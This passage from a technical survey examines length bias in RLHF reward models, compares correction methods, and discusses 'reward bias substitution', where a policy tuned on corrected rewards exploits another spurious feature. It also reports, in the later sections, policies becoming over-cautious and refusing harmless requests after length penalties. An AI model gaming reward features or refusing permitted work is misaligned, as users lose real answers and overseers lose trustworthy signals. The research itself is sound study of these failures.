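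To separate the effect of the labels from that of training, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could take a fixed set of response pairs and label them with a known scoring rule that adds a bonus $\theta$ to the longer response. At $\theta=0$ the labels depend on content alone. They would train reward models on labels with bonuses of, say, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and repeat this with different losses, numbers of passes and base models. Then they would measure how much higher each reward model scores a padded copy of an answer than the original. The reward model is the best place to measure this because a policy's behaviour also depends on $\beta$.

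If the labels are the cause, the lead should be close to $\theta$ in every setting. If training creates the bias, padded copies should lead even at $\theta=0$, or the lead should grow much faster than $\theta$ and change with the loss or the number of passes. A result in between would show how much each contributes. The reward model has to be able to learn the scoring rule well, because otherwise length could become a proxy for quality.

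Nobody appears to have run the full experiment for length, though several studies have run parts of it. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of planted bias but not the training method, while Ferrara and colleagues varied the training method but not the amount of bias. Shuieh and colleagues varied both, but on synthetic tasks. Singhal and colleagues came closest for length by balancing their datasets, though the people and rules that produced the remaining labels may still have favoured length in ways that balancing didn't remove. The condition with no bonus exists only in simulation, where Moya and colleagues' annotator used only causal features.

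## The view that length is partly a sign of quality

People who blame the labels and people who blame training both treat the preference for length as a fault, but others think some of it should stay. A fuller answer usually takes more words, and users sometimes ask for a long one, so a label that favours the longer response may be right.

Extra length in an answer can be padding, useful content or part of what the user asked for. If a user asks which day of the week 1 January 2000 fell on, one model might answer "Saturday", while another adds a greeting, a remark about calendars and an offer of further help. The additions are padding, and a preference for them is length bias. If the user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, one model might say to rinse the shirt in cold water and wash it, while another adds that the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain has gone,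 because heat sets the stain. The second answer is longer because it contains a useful warning. If the user asks for a 500-word story, a 480-word story fits the request better than a 90-word one, though it would be too long if the user had asked for 100 words.

If the longer response wins all three comparisons, a correction based only on length will weaken the model's preference for the warning and the full-length story as well as for padding.

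### What uniform suppression cost on WebGPT

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing corrections make this mistake. They trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. They compared ordinary training with length balancing, ODIN's separate length output, and their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM).

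| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where the longer response won | Errors where the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy by three to four points and more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer response was preferred.

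Bu and colleagues describe those "length-sensitive" pairs as coming from questions where users want detail. But they sorted the pairs only by which response won, without checking what the prompt asked for, so two pairs with the same question could land in different groups. The table therefore shows that the corrected models' choices differ more often from the labels when the label favours the longer response, and some increase is unavoidable when a model stops using length.

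Averaging the success rates on the two groups, as with the invented judges earlier, removes the advantage of guessing by length. The ordinary model then scores 58.2%, the balanced one 59.2%, ODIN 57.9% and ALBM 61.5%. By this measure, balancing did not lower accuracy. ALBM still scores highest, and its lead is better evidence for an adaptive correction than the other methods' loss of accuracy.

Balancing also reduced accuracy more on some test data than on others. On a set of Anthropic-HH dialogues, the balanced model was about as accurate as the ordinary one (63.3% compared with 63.4%), and its correlation with length was half as strong. On StackExchange pairs, the balanced model's accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 60.7% for the ordinary one.

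Bu and colleagues also tuned policies with these reward models. Answers averaged 198 tokens before tuning, 261 after PPO with the ordinary reward model, and 125 after PPO with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 45% of comparisons and the balanced policy's in 25%. Most of the difference came from the "length-sensitive" group, where the figures were 56% and 20%. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, and the percentages suggest a test of only 50 prompts per group. Still, the balanced policy's answers were more than a third shorter than before tuning, so they plausibly left out things that users needed.

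### Letting the prompt set the weight on length

ALBM starts from ODIN's two outputs but keeps the length output instead of discarding it. A third output, $w$, depends only on the prompt and determines how much length counts:

$$r(x,y)=r^Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

Suppose a long answer scores 1.0 higher than a short one on the length output and 0.3 lower on the quality output. If the prompt is a simple factual question and $w=0.1$, the long answer scores 0.2 lower overall. If the prompt asks for an explanation and $w=0.6$, it scores 0.3 higher.

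To test whether the weights were sensible, Bu and colleagues took questions from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured each model's accuracy once with the chosen response lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and once with the reverse. The gap between the two accuracies shows how strongly length affects the model. ALBM's gap followed the correlation between length and people's ratings in each forum more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's.

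That is an improvement only if the ratings are sound. If long legal answers impress people who can't assess them, $w$ will be high for legal questions. The prompt output learns from the same labels as everything else, so it can learn where people favour length but not whether they are right to. ALBM's advantage in accuracy over ordinary training also disappeared with other base models. It reached 63.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model, and 62.9% with Vicuna-13B, compared with 63.3%, though it beat balancing and ODIN on both.

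### The curve between length and reward

Many corrections assume that each extra token adds the same amount to the score. FiMi-RM, the method introduced in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learns the relation instead. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias. They then train a small network, $f$, that receives only the number of tokens in a response and learns to predict how the reward model's scores vary with it. Finally, they train the reward model further with an added penalty:

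$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}+\big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\,f(\mathrm{len}(y))\big)\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. The penalty changes the reward model itself until its scores no longer follow the curve, rather than subtracting the curve from the scores. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps each, so that the curve still fits the scores as they change.

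On Anthropic-HH, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that the curve became much flatter, and for the longest responses it sometimes sloped slightly downwards. A fixed penalty per token fits such a curve badly. If the reward model adds 0.5 for a length of 50 tokens, 1.0 for 100 and still 1.0 for 300, a penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the first two exactly but subtracts 3.0 from the 300-token response. That puts it two points behind the 100-token response, although the reward model gave both the same bonus for length.

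The same curve could also appear if length were partly a sign of quality. Going from 20 tokens to 80 often adds something the user needed, while going from 300 to 360 seldom does, so an unbiased model's scores could also rise steeply and then level off. The small network takes only length as input, so its curve combines any rise due to quality with the rise due to bias, and the penalty counteracts both.

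The researchers tested accuracy separately on pairs won by the longer response, which made up 58% of the test set, and on pairs won by the shorter one:

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response won | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

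They count the closer match between the two groups as success, and argue that the accuracy lost in the first group had come from a shortcut. Their policy results support this. They had reward models relabel 8,000 pairs and tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them with DPO. With FiMi-RM's labels, the tuned model's answers averaged 757 characters and won 67.3% of comparisons with the model before DPO. With the ordinary reward model's labels, they averaged 1,089 characters and won 61.7%. These are raw win rates, so a judge biased towards length would have favoured the second model's longer answers.

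But an unbiased model would not always be equally accurate on the two groups. For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs in which the better response leads by a score of 1, with the longer response better in 60 of them. If annotators judge by quality alone, the better response wins 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The longer response then wins about 55 pairs, 44 because it is better and 11 by chance. The shorter response wins the other 45 and is better in 29 of them. A reward model that always identifies the better response therefore agrees with 80% of the labels that favor the longer response (44 of 55) and 64% of those that favor the shorter one (29 of 45). This model has no length bias, and training it until the two accuracies matched would bias it against length.

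*Bias Fitting* expresses doubt in its limitations section that human preferences are independent of length, or that the right correlation is exactly zero. It notes that thorough explanations with supporting evidence tend to get higher ratings than brief, vague answers, and that some users explicitly ask for more detail.

### Telling a requested length from a favoured one

Requests for a particular length are the easiest of these cases to check, because a program can count the words. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses these counts to make new training comparisons from existing pairs.

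They first showed that ordinary reward models hardly use the prompt. They trained six of them on OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations, and then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". The models made the same choice in 88% to 92% of cases. The longer response was the chosen one in 59.8% of the test pairs, so a model could score nearly 60% by always choosing the longer response. A model that ignores the prompt can't take into account whether the user wanted a long answer. When both responses answered the question but only one kept to a stated length, the models were right about half the time.

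The obvious remedy is to add length limits to the prompts and label the response that complies as the winner. Reward models trained this way soon learned to apply the limits, but they became worse at judging content. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the response the same and change the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 40. Adding "Answer in 80 words or less" gives two new comparisons:

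- The chosen response breaks the limit, so it should score lower with the instruction than without it.
- The rejected response keeps to the limit, so it should score higher with the instruction than without it.

The loss for these comparisons is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x_1$ is the prompt with a limit that the chosen response breaks, $x_2$ is the prompt with a limit that the rejected response meets, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Each comparison has the same text on both sides, so neither its length nor its content can predict the label. Only the fit between the response and the instruction can. Both kinds of comparison are necessary. A model trained with only the first kind gave lower scores whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even if the response met it.

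To test the result, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, so that a model that only counted words would score 50%. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the new method 70% to 73%. When the method was used in DPO, four policies each beat the starting model more often than with ordinary DPO, by 12 to 22 percentage points, and all four gave shorter answers.

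It isn't obvious why this reduces the preference for length when nobody has requested a length. In the linear examples used earlier, two copies of the same text have a length difference of zero, so comparing them would not directly change the length weight. Cai and colleagues' explanation is that a model with an explicit understanding of length stops relying on it implicitly. Alternatively, the new comparisons may force the model to pay attention to the prompt, which would also help it judge content. Either way, the added labels don't indicate whether the warning about the dryer is worth its extra words.

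### What an average over both groups can hide

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a reward model without retraining it. They use 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length and with four other features, such as bold text. When the model scores a response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity, so it no longer varies between responses. This changes less than 2% of the neurons.

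They compared the method with a fixed penalty per character and with Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average score at each length. The table gives their results for FsfairX, the reward model trained on the RLHFlow data. The first two columns of numbers are RewardBench results, split by which response is correct, and the rest are from RM-Bench.

| Correction | Longer is right | Shorter is right | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
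|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons set to median | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration lowered accuracy by 29 points on RM-Bench's Easy setting, where the right answer has the richer style, and raised it by 30 on Hard, where the wrong answer does, so the overall score barely changed. The reward model went from favouring long, formatted answers to favouring short, plain ones. Equal accuracy on Easy and Hard is the right target for RM-Bench, because the same right and wrong answers appear in each style, so the change is clearly an overcorrection here.

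Averages also depend on a benchmark's mix of pairs. The RewardBench percentages imply that the shorter response is right in about 1,210 pairs and the longer one in 885, so a correction against length can help on more pairs than it can hurt. This may have contributed to the average gain that Huang and colleagues reported on RewardBench. For FsfairX, calibration would still raise the average if the mix were reversed, since accuracy rose by 8.0 points on one group and fell by only 1.7 on the other.

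Shinoda and colleagues say their method reduces bias without such a trade-off. It had almost no effect on FsfairX, where accuracy rose by about 0.1 points, or one more correct pair in each RewardBench group. With GRM, a smaller reward model, accuracy on Hard rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and accuracy on Easy fell by only 0.5 points, which is better but still a small improvement.

The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. The best was longer than the worst in 63.2% of the pairs labelled by the unmodified FsfairX, in 63.4% after the change to its neurons, and in 41.7% after calibration. Whether 41.7% is too low depends on how often the longer response was actually better, which these figures don't measure.

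### Where a standard of quality could come from

Preference labels don't record why the longer response won. Hu and colleagues split the win rate into a length-free part and an information part, but this doesn't establish how much of the information the user needed. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes alone cannot separate a shared bias from a real advantage of long answers. To correct for length, developers therefore need a standard of quality from outside the dataset, which they often leave unstated. Balancing by length, for example, assumes that the longer response deserves to win half the time at every difference in length.

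Mathematics provides a better standard, because the length of a response doesn't determine whether its answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* uses sets of three responses to the same question: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. If a reward model scores the verbose correct response above the incorrect one but the concise correct response below it, verbosity has changed the outcome. The stated aim is for length to have no effect on the reward when correctness is held fixed, not for long and short responses to score the same in general. But most prompts have no answer that can be checked this way.

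People who favour cleaning can reply that counterfactual pairs supply the missing standard. If a rewrite adds words without adding content, neither version should be preferred, so nobody has to judge which is better. Such pairs could also measure the bias in existing labels. In ordinary pairs from MultiPref, annotators choose a clearly longer response 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.99. Suppose they chose a padded copy over the original 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. If the effects of padding and content are additive in log-odds, the remaining 0.58 comes from what the longer responses contain, and cleaning should preserve it. The calculation works even with biased annotators, provided the rewrites are faithful.

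Cleaning out length bias depends on a judgment that the extra words add nothing. A definition that is padding for an expert may be what a beginner needs. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and a classifier to make that judgment. Prompts that request a length also need separate treatment, because a 90-word version of a requested 500-word story can keep the whole plot and still fail the request.

The judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mostly preferred the shorter of two rewrites of the same answer. If the annotators who label ordinary preference data are like them, they care little for extra words themselves and probably choose longer responses mostly for their content. But padding is easy to notice when the two responses are versions of the same answer. Annotators comparing two unrelated answers may be more easily impressed by length.

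## Whether a correction holds once a model is trained on it

A correction for length bias can pass its tests and still fail once a model is trained on it. Developers usually test the correction on a fixed set of responses, checking that scores no longer correlate with length and that benchmark accuracy has held up. But a policy tuned on the corrected reward model or the cleaned dataset writes new responses, in which length bias can return or a different bias can replace it. This problem applies to all three views of length bias, since each recommends a correction.

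Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure "reward bias substitution." A correction makes the policy rely less on one spurious feature, but this shifts another, and the answers either don't improve or get worse.

### Audited responses and the policy's own responses

The audit distribution, $\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}$, is the fixed test set, such as the pairs in RewardBench. The policy-induced distribution, $\mu_\pi$, consists of prompts and policy $\pi$'s responses to them. Tuning changes those responses, so it changes $\mu_\pi$ but not $\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}$.

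Let $\Phi$ be a list of measurable features, such as length and expressed confidence. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on them as

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{aud}}}[\Phi\, r]$$

These are the coefficients of a least-squares fit of the scores $r$ on the features. The length coefficient is how much the fitted score rises per unit of length when the other listed features stay the same. The simplest correction subtracts that coefficient times the length from every score. On the audit distribution, this sets the reliance on length to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the corrected scores are bound to pass an audit for length.

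To see what the correction did in practice, researchers compare two policies tuned from the same starting point with the same $\beta$, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on how the average true reward and the averages of the other spurious features changed:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
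| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays level | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### Why an audit score can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if researchers know the true reward of every audited response.

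Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, while the true reward is quality alone. The correction subtracts length. Four reference policies have normally distributed features and differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality. Under ideal tuning with $\beta=1$, the average of each feature moves by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, counting its correlation with itself as 1. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5 under the original reward and by 1 under the corrected one.

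| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit responses, features, true rewards, and scores before and after the correction. Any audit score is calculated from these, so it is the same in all four cases. Adding more pairs or a sycophancy test to the benchmark wouldn't distinguish them, because the new responses would also be the same in every case.

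Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another. In this example, the reward for confidence never changes. This policy's longer answers are less confident, so the reward for length had kept confidence down, and the correction removed that effect.

The theorem applies when the audit responses don't come from the reference policy, as in standard reward-model benchmarks. If researchers audited samples from the reference policy, they could see the correlations in the table and, with enough samples, estimate the outcome by weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Benchmarks can still be useful when the theorem applies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection (picking the highest-scoring of several responses) and 0.61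 with results after PPO.

Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the scale of the scores, which affect tuning in the same way as a change in $\beta$.

Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true reward and the other spurious features in the responses of both tuned policies. This sufficiency theorem nearly restates the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. It is useful in practice because it specifies what researchers need to report.

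### A length penalty in training

To look for substitution in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers scored responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value, 600 steps and $\beta=0.02$.

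They then tested the policies on held-out prompts, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and on TriviaQA (trivia questions with free-form answers). For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also generated an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before tuning | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
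| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% [59, 62] | 61% [59, 63] | 62% [60, 63] |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% [78, 82] | 82% [80, 83] | 84% [82, 85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% [53, 58] | 52% [47, 57] | 41% [29, 52] |

The stronger penalty lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points and made stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Tuning without a penalty caused neither decline, so the penalty is responsible. Anyone who had measured only length and MMLU would have missed both declines and judged the penalty a success. Sycophancy, which the researchers measured by how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user questioned it, showed no significant change.

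Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at $\lambda=8$ as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. They cite earlier findings that models hedge at greater length when uncertain and that reward models score confident wording higher. A length penalty discourages hedges, which the reward model didn't reward anyway.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, but only four points of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from more wrong answers, and the hedging account doesn't obviously explain why a policy that hedges less would answer fewer questions correctly. The researchers didn't directly test whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward. They also didn't count refusals, which would presumably have been marked wrong. If the small rise in confidence were incidental, the outcome would be overcorrection.

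The penalty at $\lambda=8$ also overcorrected the length bias. Tuning without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average response, while tuning with this penalty made responses 22 tokens shorter than before tuning. The milder penalty returned length to about its starting point, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or near the noise. The experiment therefore shows that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but it is weaker evidence about a penalty just large enough to offset the bias.

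It also used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Some outside support comes from a 2025 paper by Miao and co-authors, which Lamparth and colleagues cite. Miao's team applied a similar penalty in PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that quality still declined late in training as the policies became over-cautious and refused too much. Tracking confidence alone would have missed this different side effect.

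### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average score at each length. The method from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein also co-wrote, removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long responses from short ones. To imitate tuning without training a policy, they used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each prompt.

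On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a factual question a score of 1, at 50 and 150 words, and both answers to an essay question a score of 5, at 450 and 550 words. Within each prompt, the scores don't vary with length, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.94 per 100 words. Subtracting that line gives the shorter answer to each question a score 0.94 higher than the longer one.

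Something similar happened in the test. The table gives the correlation within prompts, and the length-controlled win rate of the responses that each corrected model chose over those the uncorrected model chose:

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
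| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration can leave opposite length biases on different prompts. After calibration, four of the five models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer ones. Calibration also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2's choices on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%.

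The within-prompt correlation doesn't predict quality well either. Removing the direction brought the correlation almost to zero for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 but produced the lowest win rate in the table. After calibration, the correlation was largest in the smallest Skywork model, yet that model's win rate improved slightly. Most of these effects are small, and the researchers used calibration at its default strength. Huang and colleagues did train policies in their own experiments, where calibration improved length-controlled win rates. Lamparth and colleagues, in their survey of such methods, report that the improvement was roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

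### Thirty published methods

That survey covers 30 works on correcting preference learning, and none includes enough evidence to show success by the paper's definition. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the retest above. Another twelve improved the tuned policy by some measure of quality but didn't check a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen either don't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality or don't measure it.

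Most of these works came out before anyone had proposed the standard, and missing measurements aren't evidence of failure. The more useful finding is that none of the 30 tracked confidence in the tuned policy's responses, although a correction for length is likely to affect confidence.

### What this means for cleaned data

In all their own experiments on corrections, Lamparth and colleagues change the reward, not the labels, and their proof also concerns a correction applied to a given reward. They treat data changes for DPO separately, because retraining produces a new policy without explicitly editing a score. They expect audit scores to be insufficient in that case too, but don't prove it. The comparison of two tuned policies still applies to data changes, because the measurements don't depend on how the second policy was produced.

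The argument applies more easily to a reward model retrained on cleaned pairs, because the example with four reference policies uses only the scores before and after the correction. If retraining produced the same scores as subtracting length, the four outcomes would also be the same.

Unlike subtracting length from the score, changing the data can also shift weight between features. Suppose length and the number of lists are measured on the scale of the earlier worked case. Chosen responses exceed rejected ones by 0.2 on average in each, and the mean product of the two differences is 0.3. The fitted weights are then 0.15 for both. Adding an equal number of ties that vary only length, with the same mean squared difference, changes the weights to 0.07 for length and 0.18 for lists. With an unlimited supply of such ties, they become 0 and 0.20. This removes the length bias but raises the weight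 on lists by 30%, because the fit now attributes to lists some of the preference it previously attributed to length. Ties that also vary lists would prevent this, provided the developer thinks of lists.

At least seven of the surveyed works change the data. The table follows the survey's account of them, and side effects here means features other than quality measured in the tuned policy's responses:

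| Work | Change to the data | Quality of the tuned policy | Side effects tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Length balancing | Fell on RLCD, rose on StackExchange | None |
| Bu and colleagues (as a baseline) | Length balancing | Fell | None |
| Liu and colleagues (RRM) | Added pairs with responses from other prompts | Rose | Length |
| Kim and colleagues | Counterfactual pairs | Rose | None |
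| CROME | Added pairs based on an LLM's list of quality criteria | Rose | Length, refusals |
| HelpSteer | Separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity | Not isolated | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Reweighted pairs | No policy tuned | None |

Adding pairs has the better record after training. RRM raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% with shorter answers, and CROME raised it from 52.4% to 59.9%. Of the seven works, only CROME measured refusals. The responses its reward model selected refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected by the uncorrected reward model. This increase is small and may not be real, but the other six works would have missed a similar one.

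Two earlier results suggest that data changes can cause substitution in reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, miscalibration rose slightly for sycophancy and structure, and after Wang and colleagues' reweighting, accuracy dropped on harmless questions. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as either the loss of useful information about length or a shift towards rewarding refusals. Whether policies tuned on these reward models would show the same changes is untested.

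### The test for a claimed correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a test that applies to cleaned data with little change:

1. List the spurious features to track before starting. The list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
2. Tune a policy with and without the correction from the same reference model, or use best-of-n selection if training is too expensive. For cleaning, this means one policy tuned on the original pairs and one on the cleaned pairs.
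3. Report the change in every listed feature and in true quality, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
4. Report the spread of reward scores before and after, so that readers can see whether the correction changed the effective value of $\beta$.
5. Repeat the comparison with at least one reference model from a different family.
6. If quality doesn't improve, try the correction at partial strength. An improvement at some lower strength means that the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something useful.

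When a correction is estimated from data, they also advise repeating the work with a different source of judgments, such as people instead of an LLM, because the outcome can depend on the audit distribution.

Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is related to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for differences between models and posts. A correction that favours short answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones. However, the association is observational, and the length penalty in the main experiment didn't make the policy significantly more sycophantic.

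Small changes need to be compared with the noise. If a correction affects none of five tracked features and each comparison has a 5% false positive rate, at least one feature will appear to have changed 23% of the time, assuming independent errors. The test can also rule out substitution only among the tracked features. True quality is still the hardest thing to measure, because few prompts have reference answers as TriviaQA's do.
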